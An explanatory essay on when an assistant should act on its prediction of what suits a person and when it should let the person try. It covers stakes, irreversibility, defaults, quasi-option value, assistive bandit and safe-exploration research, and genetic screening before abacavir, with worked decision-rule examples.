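# When an assistant should predict what suits a person instead of letting them try: stakes and irreversibility

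## Predicting for someone versus letting them find out

People often learn which foods, medicines, kinds of work and places to live suit them by trying them. Someone who can predict the result may be able to spare them the attempt. Doctors, parents and friends have usually made these predictions, and now software often does, using records of what happened to many similar people. Several fields have examined when such an assistant should act on its prediction and when it should let the person find out. Economists study how consumers discover their own tastes, legal scholars argue over what should happen to people who make no choice, and computer scientists build AI agents for users who may not yet know what they want.

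An assistant might face two choices on behalf of the same person. One is about an imaginary drug for a painful chronic illness, which helps most patients but kills three in every thousand. The assistant has read the person's medical record and predicts that the drug would kill this person. The other choice is about a song, which the assistant predicts the person will dislike. Suppose both kinds of warning are right nine times out of ten.

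Nearly everyone would want the assistant to keep them off the drug, at least if another drug works almost as well. They would miss a slightly better medicine one time in ten and avoid death the other nine. The advice would be right even if nine warnings in ten were false. The assistant has little reason to step in with the song, even though its prediction is just as accurate. A bad song wastes three minutes, or twenty seconds if the person can skip it. One time in ten the person would have liked it, and perhaps also the singer's other records and a style of music they would never have looked for. Since accuracy is the same in both cases, it can't be why predicting seems right for the drug and trying seems right for the song. The cases differ in the size and permanence of the loss, and in the value of what the person would have learned.

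A *trial* means taking an option to find out by experience whether it suits you. *Exploration* is a series of trials made partly for what they teach. Someone who plays a jazz record from every decade is exploring, even if the 1940s record bores them. In a *shortcut*, an assistant uses a prediction in place of a trial, either to choose an option or to rule one out. The *fallback* is whatever the person has or uses if they don't take the option, such as the other drug, another song, or silence. Whether a shortcut is justified depends a good deal on the fallback. If no other drug existed and the illness were fatal, a warning that is wrong nine times in ten would be a poor reason to withhold treatment.

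*Stakes* are the size of the loss if the option turns out not to suit the person. An *irreversible trial* is one whose bad result nobody can undo, or only with great difficulty or expense. High stakes and irreversibility often occur together, as they do with the lethal drug, but a week of violent nausea is a serious loss that ends when the patient stops the pills, and an ugly small tattoo is a minor one that is permanent. An *irreversible refusal* means turning down an option that will not be available again, such as a job offer that lapses on Friday or a band's last concert.

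Finally, a *false exclusion* is a prediction that rules out an option that would have suited the person. This mistake is unusually hard to notice, because someone who never hears a song they would have loved can't complain about it the way they could about a bad song they heard. The assistant therefore gets no correction, and its records make it look more accurate than it is.

### Why asking is not enough

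The assistant can ask people what they want, but this works only when they already have a preference, and often they don't. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) uses a distinction that economists drew in the 1970s between three kinds of product feature. People can state a preference about *search* features, such as price, straight away. They can judge *experience* features only after seeing real examples. They need someone to explain *credence* features, such as the choice between viscose and lyocell fabric, before they can state a preference.

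The three researchers asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent, then asked each of them ten questions, one per feature. Participants could answer, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Everyone asked for help on at least one feature, and 44% needed both examples and explanations over the ten questions. People went on to state a preference in 85% of the cases where they had asked for examples and 75% of those where they had asked for an explanation. Which features gave trouble varied from person to person, and gender was the only one that everyone classed the same way.

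The same team then tested five leading language models on simulated shoppers who began with few formed preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right item 94.3% of the time when it had the full list of preferences from the start. When it talked with a shopper for up to five turns and the shopper made the final pick, the pair succeeded 27.6% of the time. No model passed 56% on clothes, films or books, even though the simulation made the task easier by letting one good example or explanation settle a preference permanently.

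Even the success rates in the human study are weak evidence about what happens when people actually try things. Saracay and colleagues counted a preference as formed once the participant typed one in, and nobody wore a sweater. A person can look at pictures, say confidently that they like wool, and discover after wearing it for an hour that it itches.

People do not automatically learn from experience, however, and whoever arranges the experience has a good deal of power over what they learn. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?*, model a consumer who does not know her own tastes at first. Her enjoyment of a bundle of goods is a known baseline, plus the amount of each good times its true value to her, plus random noise. She estimates the values by ordinary least squares regression on everything she has consumed so far. If **X**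 is the table of her past bundles and σ² is the variance of the noise, the uncertainty of her estimates is σ²(**X**′**X**)⁻¹, which depends on how the goods were combined as well as on how often she had them.

For example, suppose she has coffee alone five times and cake alone five times. The variance of her estimate for coffee is then σ²/5. If she instead has coffee with cake nine times and coffee alone once, she drinks twice as much coffee, but the variance rises to σ², the same as if she had only had the single cup alone. This is because she learns from the nine pairings only how much she likes the two together. In the model, bundles that repeat popular past combinations slow learning down, and bundles that break those combinations speed it up. Real consumers are worse at statistics than this one and their tastes change, but an assistant that selects someone's experiences still determines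 what they are able to find out.

The assistant also has to learn what suits the person, sometimes while the person is still finding out. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study a robot that helps a person play a set of slot machines with unknown payouts. The robot sees which lever the person pulls but never sees what the machine pays. Most methods for inferring preferences from behaviour assume that people choose roughly what is best for them. These methods can go wrong when someone is still experimenting, because the person may pull a lever only out of curiosity. Chan and colleagues found that people who play better alone do not always do better with the robot's help. A weaker player can end up ahead if their choices reveal more about the payouts.

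### Ranking, ruling out, choosing

An assistant can use a prediction in three ways. It can rank the options and let the person try whichever they like, rule some out so the person never sees them, or make the choice itself, for example by playing a song, ordering a sweater or booking a flight. Ranking is only advice, because the person can still try everything. Ruling out and choosing are shortcuts, because the prediction replaces trying.

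Choosing, ruling out and ranking fail in different ways. When the assistant chooses badly, the person experiences the result and can object, but learns nothing about the options it rejected. Ruling out produces the silent false exclusions described above. Ranking is safe with six options, but with thousands it effectively rules out the low-ranked ones, because nobody reads to the bottom. The clothing catalogue in the shopping test held 37,570 items, and the simulated customer chose from a final report of five.

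People have long asked how much authority to give human helpers. *Second-Order Decisions* (Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit, 1998) describes a continuum from "mere consultation" to full authority over the outcome. The paper lists eight strategies people use to avoid ordinary decisions or make them easier, including following a rule, delegating, taking small reversible steps, and picking at random. Choosing one of these strategies is a second-order decision.

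By their test, which they call somewhat crude, rational people try to minimise the sum of the cost of deciding and the cost of error. The cost of deciding includes time, anxiety and boredom as well as money. The cost of error depends on the number, size and kind of mistakes a strategy produces. The strategies distribute these costs differently. A rule takes hard thought beforehand and little afterwards, so it is worth the effort when similar decisions recur. Delegation moves the work to someone else and makes sense when a competent and trustworthy delegate is available. Picking takes almost no effort and works well when the options are about equally good.

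Small steps suit a person who lacks reliable information and has reason to fear unforeseen consequences. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit give the examples of a woman who goes to night school to see whether law really interests her and a couple who live together before deciding on marriage. They also cite computer experiments by the psychologist Dietrich Dörner, who asked people to solve the problems of a simulated region through measures such as drilling wells and vaccinating children. Most participants caused a calamity. The few who succeeded took small steps that they could reverse.

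An assistant can use the same device, a *staged trial*, which is kept small, supervised or returnable so that a bad result does little harm. This often removes the need to choose between predicting and trying. But if the imaginary drug kills regardless of dose, no first step is small enough, and steps that are harmless one at a time can add up, as cigarettes do. Sunstein also observes, in the revised version of *Second-Order Decisions* (2023), that going slowly is a large, if temporary, decision in favour of the status quo. That may be the wrong decision for someone facing an irreversible refusal.

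Sunstein adds two warnings against treating the sum of decision costs and error costs as literal arithmetic. The costs differ in kind, and no single scale fits them all. People also sometimes want responsibility for a decision that others would make better, and losing that responsibility is neither a decision cost nor an error cost. The sum doesn't count learning separately either, although the night-school example makes little sense without it.

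### Defaults, and what they fail to teach

Sunstein's work on default rules, which determine what happens to people who do nothing, also considers learning. *Impersonal Default Rules vs. Active Choices vs. Personalized Default Rules* (Sunstein, 2012) compares three arrangements: one default for everybody, no default (so each person must choose), and a default fitted to each person using data about them. An assistant that chooses for its user but lets them object supplies a personalized default.

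A right to object gives people limited protection, because they tend to keep defaults. New Jersey once made a cheaper car insurance policy without a full right to sue the default, and about 20% of motorists paid to add the right. In Pennsylvania, the default was the more expensive policy with that right, and 75% kept it. Sunstein attributes such results to inertia, a belief that whoever set the default had a good reason, and reluctance to give up what one already seems to have. Defaults have less effect when people know what they want. When a British savings plan set default contributions at 12% of pay, a high rate, only about a quarter of employees were still contributing at that rate a year later.

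When an assistant chooses a default, the ability to opt out protects people with clear preferences. People whose preferences have not yet formed are the most likely to leave a bad default alone, and they would also learn the most from a trial.

Sunstein compares three approaches by the burden of deciding and the harm from mistakes. A single default for everyone works well when the subject is confusing, people would rather not choose, and their needs are similar. Making people choose works better when they differ, when the subject is familiar, or when those who would set the default are ignorant or self-interested. Personalized defaults, if accurate, seem to work better than either, because they allow for differences between people without taking up anyone's time. Spouses already do this when they order for each other in restaurants, although Sunstein notes that people often misjudge what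 their family and friends like.

There is a serious case for letting others decide. Sunstein quotes the economist Esther Duflo, who points out that the well-off have many decisions made for them and are freer as a result. Nobody could try everything, and a person who had to choose every setting on a new phone would have less time for choices they care about.

Sunstein concedes in a footnote that personalized defaults "do not promote learning", and that making people choose is preferable on that count. According to the abstract of the 2012 draft, personalized defaults offer almost all the advantages of active choosing, at least when those who set them can be trusted. The abstract of *Deciding by Default*, a law-review article on the same subject, says "most (not all)". Sunstein's later work discusses learning in the main text. *Choosing Not to Choose* (Sunstein, 2014) counts learning, and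 the development of one's own preferences and values, among the reasons to make people choose. It also reports that most people surveyed rejected "predictive shopping", in which a seller uses their past choices to buy for them. *Default Rules Are Better Than Active Choosing (Often)* (Sunstein, 2017) lists three things to investigate: whether learning matters, whether people find choosing a burden or a pleasure, and whether a default would give them what they would want if informed.

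People learn different things from choosing and from trying. Having to choose gives them practice in weighing options, but they learn their own tastes largely by trying the options. Someone who fills in a pension form with great care may not discover for thirty years whether the plan suited them, whereas they can tell within a minute whether they like a song that an app played by default. An assistant can therefore do all the choosing and still help people learn their tastes, provided that it sometimes picks something it is unsure about.

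### Four questions for any case

Whether an assistant should predict what suits someone or let them find out depends on how bad a wrong trial would be, whether the person could undo it, how good the prediction is, and what the person would learn from trying. A formula can put these factors on one scale, but each has its own complication.

The harm of a wrong trial matters only in comparison with the fallback, which may also be harmful. Cautious assistants tend to consider whether the person can undo a trial but overlook whether they can undo a refusal. Predictions can be wrong in two ways, by recommending an unsuitable option or by ruling out a suitable one, and everyday use reveals mainly the first kind of error. Measuring how often the second occurs requires letting at least a few people try options the assistant would have ruled out.

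The value of a lesson depends on how many later choices it can inform. A patient who takes a drug and finds that it is dangerous to them could have learned this beforehand from a good test, and the lesson applies to that drug and perhaps a few similar ones. A teenager who spends a month listening to unfamiliar music may use what they learn for decades, including what they learn from the music they hated.

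## How to weigh harm avoided against benefit and learning lost

Harm, reversibility, accuracy and learning can be combined in one inequality. It is a simplification made for this reference and does not come from the literature. It compares two policies for one person facing an unfamiliar option. Under the first, the person tries the option. Under the second, an assistant predicts whether the option will suit them, rules it out if it predicts a poor fit, and otherwise lets them try it.

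### A rule for one option

Let *p* be the chance that the option suits the person. Compared with the fallback, they gain *G* if it does and lose *L* if it doesn't. The expected value of trying the option is *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*, plus the value of what they learn from the trial.

A prediction changes both halves of that sum. Among options that would not suit the person, it rightly rules out a share *d*, which cuts the expected loss to (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L*. Among options that would have suited them, it wrongly rules out a share *f*, the rate of false exclusion, which cuts the expected gain to *p*(1 − *f*)*G*. The person also misses the lessons of the trials that no longer happen, worth *S* on average, and the prediction costs *k* in money, time or privacy. Subtract the value of trying from the value of predicting, and most of the terms cancel. Relying on the prediction beats trying when

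(1 − *p*)*dL* > *pfG* + *S* + *k*

The left side is the harm avoided, and the right side consists of the benefit lost when the assistant wrongly rules out an option, the learning lost and the effort of predicting.

Learning is easy to count twice here. Someone who discovers a song they love will play it again, and those later plays belong in *G*. *S* covers only the lessons that carry over to other choices, such as a new liking for the genre, and what the assistant would have learned about the person. *S* is smaller if the prediction comes with an explanation that teaches some of the same things.

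Two invented examples, in arbitrary units, show how differently the terms can fall:

| | Dangerous drug | Song |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it suits the person (*p*) | 0.95 | 0.2 |
| Gain over the fallback if it does (*G*) | 5 | 40 |
| Loss if it does not (*L*) | 1,000 | 1 |
| Share of unsuitable cases rightly ruled out (*d*) | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Rate of false exclusion (*f*) | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Harm avoided, (1 − *p*)*dL* | 45 | 0.64 |
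| Benefit lost, *pfG* | 0.24 | 2.4 |

For the drug, predicting is worthwhile if the learning lost and the effort of predicting total less than 44.76 units. For the song, predicting does 1.76 units more harm than good, even if it takes no effort and the trial teaches nothing. If hearing an unfamiliar song also teaches the listener something worth 2 units, the average learning lost, *S*, is 1.4 units because the assistant rules out 70% of songs, and the net harm rises to 3.16 units.

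The drug test is the prediction to follow, even though its warnings are right less often than the song predictor's. Out of 100 songs, the song predictor rules out 70, and the person would dislike 64 of those, so 91% of its warnings are correct. Out of 1,000 patients, the drug test flags 92 or 93, of whom only 45 would have come to harm, so more than half of its warnings are false.

If we leave out *S* and *k*, predicting is better than letting the person try when *d*/*f* is larger than *pG* divided by (1 − *p*)*L*. For the song predictor, *d*/*f* would have to be above 10, but it is 2.7. If the predictor still caught 80% of the bad songs, it would have to cut its false exclusions from 30% to below 8%. For the drug test, *d*/*f* has to be above 0.095, and it is 18.

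That last requirement is so low that even a coin toss, which has a ratio of 1, meets it. Giving everyone this drug has an expected result of −45.25 per patient, so almost anything that keeps people off it is an improvement. The inequality leaves out a third policy, which is to give everyone the fallback. With the test, the drug brings an average gain of 4.51 and an average loss of 5, because the test still misses one vulnerable patient in ten. The net result is slightly below zero, so these patients should all have the fallback, without testing. A test that caught 95% of the vulnerable patients would halve the remaining loss and make the drug worth offering. Setting learning aside, a prediction must therefore also meet a second condition, that *p*(1 − *f*)*G* exceeds (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L* + *k*.

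The same calculation works with real figures, such as those for the genetic tests some patients have before taking abacavir, an HIV drug, or fluoropyrimidine chemotherapy. The figure most often missing is *f*, because false exclusions are hard to notice.

### Where reversibility enters

If the person can undo a trial, *L* is smaller and consists of the harm done before they notice, the time, effort or money needed to go back, and any damage that remains. Suppose doctors could start the dangerous drug at a tiny dose under observation, so that a bad reaction did 4 units of harm instead of 1,000. The test would then avoid harm worth 0.18 but lose benefit worth 0.24, so doctors should drop it even if it were free. The test would avoid more harm than the benefit it loses only if a bad reaction did more than about 5.3 units of harm. Making the first step safer, as a staged trial does, can therefore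 be worth more than improving the prediction.

If the person can revisit a refusal, less benefit is lost to false exclusion. Let *r* be the share of wrongly excluded options that come back soon enough to give their full benefit. The benefit lost is then *pf*(1 − *r*)*G*. For the song, *r* would have to exceed 73% before the harm avoided outweighed the benefit lost. A listener with a radio and talkative friends might hear that many of the missing songs anyway, but one who hears only what the assistant plays will not. Because people tend to leave defaults alone, *r* can be close to zero even for an option that anyone could restore with two taps.

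An irreversible trial therefore favors predicting, because *L* stays at full size, while an irreversible refusal favors letting the person try, because the cost of wrongly excluding them stays at full size.

### The value of keeping a choice open

In early economic work on irreversibility, Arrow and Fisher (*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, 1974) and Claude Henry (1974) studied how a planner should decide whether to develop wild land that could not be restored, before knowing its value if left wild. They showed that a planner who expects to learn more should be slower to develop than one who only compares the options' expected values based on current knowledge. *Quasi-option value* is the extra value of keeping a choice open when more will be known later.

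Suppose someone inherits a cottage and can either sell it now or live in it for a year first. A sale is final. Selling now is worth 10 this year and 60 over the following years, for a total of 70. Keeping the cottage is worth 5 this year. After that, it is equally likely to be worth 100, if village life suits the owner, or 10, if it doesn't. Those later years are worth 55 on average, so keeping the cottage for good is worth 60, and a comparison of averages favours selling now.

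But the owner who moves in will know by the end of the year whether village life suits them. If it does, they stay and get 100. If it doesn't, they sell and get 60. Waiting is therefore worth 5 plus the average of 100 and 60, or 85, which is more than either of the other plans.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, measure quasi-option value as the amount that learning adds for someone who has not yet committed. An owner who kept the cottage for a year but learned nothing would do best to sell it then, for a total of 65. Learning raises the total to 85, so the quasi-option value is 20. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, gets the same number by calculating the expected loss from being unable to reverse a sale. Half the time, an owner who had sold would want to reverse the sale and loses 40 by being unable to. The owner should sell at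 once only if selling beats keeping by more than 20 in the first year, and here it exceeds that threshold by 5.

Definitions differ somewhat. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, compares waiting with the better of the two immediate commitments, which gives 85 − 70, or 15. Investment theorists value the right to postpone a project the same way. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that this measure and the environmental one are formally equivalent. The cottage is a counterexample, because the first measure gives 15 and the environmental one gives 20. The two agree only when the person would hold off in the first year even without expecting to learn anything. The main points are not in dispute: the quantity is never negative, and it doesn't depend on disliking risk, as the example shows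 with an owner who cares only about averages.

Acting now can be better than waiting even when quasi-option value is positive, as the journal article *Quasi-option value: Some misconceptions dispelled* (1987) set out to clarify. If a buyer's offer made selling worth 40 this year instead of 10, selling at once would bring in 100 and waiting only 85, although the value of keeping the choice open would still be 20. Waiting is also pointless if the owner will learn nothing from it. An owner who rents the cottage out for a year and never visits it ends up with 65 and would have done better to sell.

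Quasi-option value can be substantial. Fisher and Hanemann consider a partly hypothetical case of a mountain tract in Mexico where a wild relative of corn grows, which breeders might one day use to produce corn that regrows every year. On their assumptions, the expected future benefit of developing the tract is $3.1 billion, against $0.8 billion for preserving it. Quasi-option value is still $328 million, so developing now makes sense only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than $328 million.

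Measurements outside such constructed cases are few, and their results are mixed. The OECD chapter reports a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests are worth. It also reports a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, who would pay over three quarters less if it meant giving up the chance to wait a year and learn more.

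*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the prospect of learning justifies holding back in more situations than economists had recognised, but not when people strongly resist moving consumption from one period to another.

### When irreversibility favours predicting and when it favours trying

Quasi-option value supports trying the cottage but not the drug, because the irreversible act is selling in the first case and the trial itself in the second. The owner can live in the cottage for a year and still sell it, but the drug may kill the patient. A blood test, like the year in the cottage, is a way to learn more before making an irreversible choice.

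Fisher and Hanemann's model assumes that what the planner learns by the second period does not depend on whether they developed the land in the first, an assumption they flag as very important. Botanists find out what a wild plant is worth by studying it, and they would learn nothing from clearing the forest. A laboratory test for a dangerous drug fits the assumption, because the patient learns without taking the drug. A song or a job often doesn't fit, because people learn much of what they know about it by hearing it or doing it, so delaying the trial also delays that learning.

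Irreversibility is a reason to learn before committing. It favours a prediction over a trial only when the trial is itself the commitment. If the trial is harmless and the commitment comes later, as with a year in the cottage, irreversibility strengthens the case for the trial.

Irreversibility also strengthens the case for trying now when the option will expire, because refusing then can't be undone. Suppose a job has a 40% chance of suiting someone. If it suits them, it is worth 50, or 45 if they start a year later. If it doesn't, they will quit after a few months and be worse off by 10. A friend is about to start a similar job and can give a reliable report within the year. Accepting now has an expected value of 14, while waiting for the report and accepting only if it is good has an expected value of 18. But if the offer lapses on Friday, waiting is worth nothing, so the person should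 accept now, without knowing whether the job suits them. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives a matching condition for irreversible investment, which is that an investor should commit only when waiting would lose more than the information gained is worth.

Some choices are irreversible in both directions. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where nobody can recover money spent on cutting emissions or undo the warming that follows from not spending it. In such cases, waiting also removes one of the options.

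### Helping someone who is still learning

The rule deals with one option at a time and assumes *p*, *d* and *f* are known. An assistant that helps with hundreds of choices has to learn these numbers, largely by watching what the person chooses. Chan and colleagues' slot-machine robot has this problem in a game they call the assistive multi-armed bandit. In every round, the person asks for one of several levers, and the robot pulls either that lever or another one. The person sees which lever the robot pulled and what it paid, but the robot can learn about the payouts only from the person's later requests. *Regret* is the total shortfall compared with pulling the best lever every time.

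If the person already knows which lever is best and only occasionally requests the wrong one, the robot can simply pull the lever they have requested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the expected regret then stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts. Someone who has to discover the best lever by playing cannot avoid regret that keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of time.

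A robot that copies a person's most frequent choice can do badly when the person is still learning. Suppose the person is a *greedy* learner, who always asks for the lever with the best average so far. A familiar lever is worth 0.5 a pull and another is worth 0.7, but the better one happens to pay nothing the first few times, so the person goes back to the familiar one. Once the person has requested the familiar lever most often, the robot starts pulling it too. Nobody tries the better lever again, so the bad first impression is never corrected, and each new request for the familiar lever reinforces the robot's choice. The pair then lose an average of 0.2 a round forever. Because this kind of unlucky start has a nonzero probability, the average regret per round does not fall to zero.

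The remedy is for the robot to do some exploring itself. It sets aside rounds to try each lever, less and less often but without ever stopping, and in all other rounds it pulls the lever the person has requested most. If the person asks for the lever with the best record more often than any other, the average regret per round goes to zero. Chan and colleagues give the example of a robot that tidies a desk, which could show the owner a layout that is better for their posture and that they would never have tried.

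They also trained robots to help simulated players choose among four levers over 50 rounds. One player usually picked the lever that had paid best so far, but picked at random one time in ten. A robot trained for this kind of player increased the player's winnings by 2.1. A robot trained on the assumption that the player already knew the best lever reduced the same player's winnings by almost 4. For four of the five kinds of learner they tested, players did worse with a robot trained on this mistaken assumption than with no help.

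Staying with a lever after a win and switching after a loss is a weak strategy, but players who used it turned out to be easy to help. The robot can tell from each request exactly what the last pull paid, so in principle it can play as well as if it saw the money. With a trained robot, these players had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy.

In another version of the game, the robot moves first in each round and either pulls a lever itself or lets the person choose. The trained robots went through three phases. They first pulled all the levers about equally, to give the person a fair idea of each. Then they let the person choose and watched. Finally, they pulled the lever that seemed best. Robots trained to help someone who already knew which lever was best skipped the first phase. In the rule, *S* is large when 50 rounds remain and close to zero in the last one,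 so an assistant should accept more bad trials early.

These players were all simulated, and small changes to them can remove most of the benefit. In *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021) simulated a player who gives too much weight to losses and a robot programmed to account for this bias. When the riskier lever was better, the robot raised the average return from 82.0 to 84.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. A player without the bias scored 100.4. When the safer lever was better, the robot's correction slightly lowered the return.

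The proof that a robot can help such learners has a more serious limit for medicine and other dangerous choices. In the proof, the robot pulls every lever infinitely often, which is possible only if the player survives each pull. If one lever has a 0.3% chance of killing the player on each pull, half of all players will be dead after about 231 pulls of it, and all of them will eventually die if the pulls never stop.

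### Learning when some mistakes are final

If some mistakes are fatal, an assistant that can learn only by acting has no reliable way to avoid them in general. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent faces two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and can't tell beforehand which is which. It can only guess unless it gets information from elsewhere, such as from a mentor who knows what to do.

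Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out how much a mentor helps an agent avoid catastrophe, which they define as any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error. In each of *T* rounds, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent's chance of avoiding it in every round is the product of these probabilities. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only by asking. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round minus the agent's.

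Their first theorem shows that if an agent asks in a shrinking fraction of rounds as the game gets longer, its worst-case regret approaches 1. This means that the mentor would certainly have avoided catastrophe and the agent almost certainly causes one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, each with its own correct action. An agent that rarely asks gets no advice about most of the regions and has to guess in them. Each wrong guess carries only a tiny risk, but the risks add up. Knowing in advance which situations are coming doesn't help the agent.

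The second theorem shows that an agent can avoid this result under two assumptions. First, the mentor's policy must belong to a known family that is simple enough for an agent to learn by ordinary methods if mistakes were harmless. (For some of these families, the situations must also not be too concentrated in one place.) Second, what the mentor does in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar ones. Under these assumptions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking both go to zero as *T* grows. It mostly follows its best guess about the mentor's policy, occasionally asks at random to improve that guess, and always asks when a situation is too unlike those in which the mentor has recommended the action it would otherwise take.

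The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an agent with a careless mentor learns to be about as careless. "Going to zero" can also be very slow. If we leave out constants and logarithms, the limit on requests grows as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of features needed to describe a situation. In a million rounds, that allows about 100,000 requests with one feature and about 720,000 with ten. The bound on the extra risk of catastrophe, calculated the same way, is 1% with one feature and 52% with ten. These are upper limits without their constants, not forecasts, but they show how much the result depends on situations being simple to describe.

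An agent that stays safe might achieve little else, and Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open whether a safe agent could also earn high rewards when some steps are irreversible. The 2025 paper proves that it can under similar assumptions. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, and the share of rounds in which it asks for help still goes to zero. The upper bound on requests is somewhat lower, at about 32,000 in a million rounds with one feature and 530,000 with ten.

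Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. It has to measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, and nobody knows how to build a detector that can. They also point out that it cannot learn from near misses, whereas a person who survives serious food poisoning may be more careful afterwards. A staged trial is designed to produce lessons of that kind, so the theorems may understate what a careful assistant could learn.

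In the decision rule, a mentor such as a doctor is a predictor with a high *k*, which includes the doctor's time. The theorems allow an assistant to start consulting the doctor less about patients who resemble those the doctor has already advised on, but never simply because a long time has passed without an accident.

Often there is no mentor. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can only act or abstain. Abstaining always yields zero, like the fallback in the rule, and reveals nothing about what acting would have done. Acting can gain at most 1 but lose any amount. The agent knows that acting is beneficial in one familiar kind of situation and that the result changes gradually as situations become less familiar.

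Many standard learning methods begin by trying every action once. Liaw and Plaut prove that this first try alone can have an infinite expected loss if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough. Their algorithm acts only within a limited distance of familiar situations, and stops acting wherever the evidence already shows harm. If situations keep arriving from the same source, the algorithm's average regret goes to zero. But if every situation is far from anything familiar, no method can guarantee that average regret goes to zero, and the agent does best to abstain every time.

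## Genetic tests before abacavir and fluoropyrimidine chemotherapy

Abacavir, a treatment for HIV, resembles the imaginary dangerous drug in the worked examples. Most patients take it without trouble, but a few have a severe immune reaction, and a genetic test can identify nearly everyone at risk before they start the drug. A large randomized trial compared testing first with starting the drug untested, so most of the figures needed for the decision rule are available.

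### How abacavir causes harm

Cells display fragments of their own proteins on their surface, in the groove of HLA molecules. T cells, a type of white blood cell, bind to these fragments and attack cells whose fragments they recognize as foreign. HLA genes differ widely between people, and the version that makes abacavir dangerous is HLA-B*57:01. Negrini, Nicola and colleagues (2026) explain in *Human leukocyte antigen pharmacogenetics in infectious diseases* that the drug fits into the groove of this version and changes which fragments it can hold. T cells are then exposed to fragments of the patient's own proteins that are new to them, and attack healthy cells.

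According to *Keystone Epitope Theory*, about 45% of people who carry the variant tolerate abacavir, and experiments in mice suggest that other T cells suppress the immune attack.

The reaction is a mixture of symptoms such as fever, rash, vomiting, exhaustion and breathlessness. It usually begins within six weeks, gets worse with further doses and clears up within about three days of stopping. Taking abacavir again is more dangerous. Symptoms can then return within hours and can include a fatal drop in blood pressure. The first course has primed the immune system, which presumably no longer needs a week or more to respond.

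A first trial of abacavir is therefore mostly reversible if the patient stops promptly, but it can make a second trial deadly. The early symptoms of a reaction closely resemble an infection or a side effect of another HIV drug. A doctor who only suspects a reaction still has to withdraw abacavir permanently.

### The PREDICT-1 trial

*HLA-B\*5701 Screening for Hypersensitivity to Abacavir* (Mallal, Phillips and colleagues, 2008) reports on PREDICT-1, a trial with 1,956 patients in 19 countries who had never taken abacavir. The researchers tested half of the patients for the HLA-B\*5701 allele beforehand and kept carriers off the drug. The other half could start abacavir whether or not they carried the allele, and the researchers tested their blood only at the end. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was in which group. For six weeks, the researchers monitored everyone who took abacavir.

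Doctors diagnosed a reaction to abacavir in 7.8% of the unscreened patients and 3.4% of the screened ones. Many of these diagnoses were probably wrong, because doctors in earlier blinded trials had diagnosed the reaction in 2 to 7% of patients who were not taking abacavir. Six to ten weeks later, Mallal and colleagues therefore tested the diagnosed patients with a skin patch containing the drug to see whether their immune systems responded. The patch tests confirmed a reaction in 2.7% of unscreened patients and in none of the screened ones. A patch test works only on someone who has already taken abacavir, so it can't replace the genetic test.

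The unscreened group also shows how often the genetic test is right. Of the 48 carriers with a clear outcome, 23 had a confirmed reaction, so the test's *positive predictive value*, the share of positive results that are correct, was 47.9%. None of the 794 non-carriers had a confirmed reaction, so the *negative predictive value*, the share of negative results that are correct, was 100%.

GlaxoSmithKline, which developed abacavir, paid for the trial, and Mallal was the sole shareholder of a company with a patent pending on the test. The diagnosing doctors did not know who had been screened, so these interests had little chance to affect the main comparison.

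### What the decision rule recommends

If 60 of 1,000 patients carry the variant, screening keeps all 60 off abacavir. About 29 of them would have had a confirmed reaction, and about 31 would not. Almost no learning is lost, so ignoring the cost of the test, screening is worthwhile if 29*L* is larger than 31*G*, where *L* is the harm of a reaction and *G* is what a patient who tolerates abacavir gains from it compared with another HIV drug. This means a reaction has to be more than about 1.1 times as bad as having to use another drug.

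That figure is uncertain because it is based on only 48 carriers. The 95% confidence interval for the positive predictive value runs from 33% to 63%, which corresponds to a threshold from 2.0 to 0.6. Even the higher threshold would matter only to a patient who found taking a different pill very unpleasant.

The count of 31 also overstates the harm of screening, because some of those patients would have lost the drug anyway. Only 19 of the 49 carriers in the unscreened group went the six weeks without a doctor diagnosing a reaction, correctly or not. On this count, screening 1,000 patients prevents about 37 diagnoses and denies abacavir to about 23 people who would have stayed on it, and the threshold drops to about 0.6. Mallal and colleagues give similar round figures, with four diagnoses prevented and two patients denied the drug for every 100 screened.

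A prediction that is wrong half the time is acceptable here because the people it wrongly excludes lose little by taking another HIV drug. If abacavir were the only HIV drug, and going untreated were 50 times as bad as a reaction, the test would do more than 50 times as much harm as good. In that case, doctors should ignore the result and treat carriers under close supervision.

If another drug were just as good as abacavir for everyone, doctors could prescribe that drug and skip the test. The test is useful when abacavir has some advantage for the 940 patients in 1,000 who don't carry the variant. Without a test, giving everyone abacavir makes sense only if a reaction is less than about 34 times as bad as using another drug instead. With the test, almost nobody has a confirmed reaction, so non-carriers can take abacavir even if a reaction would be much worse than that.

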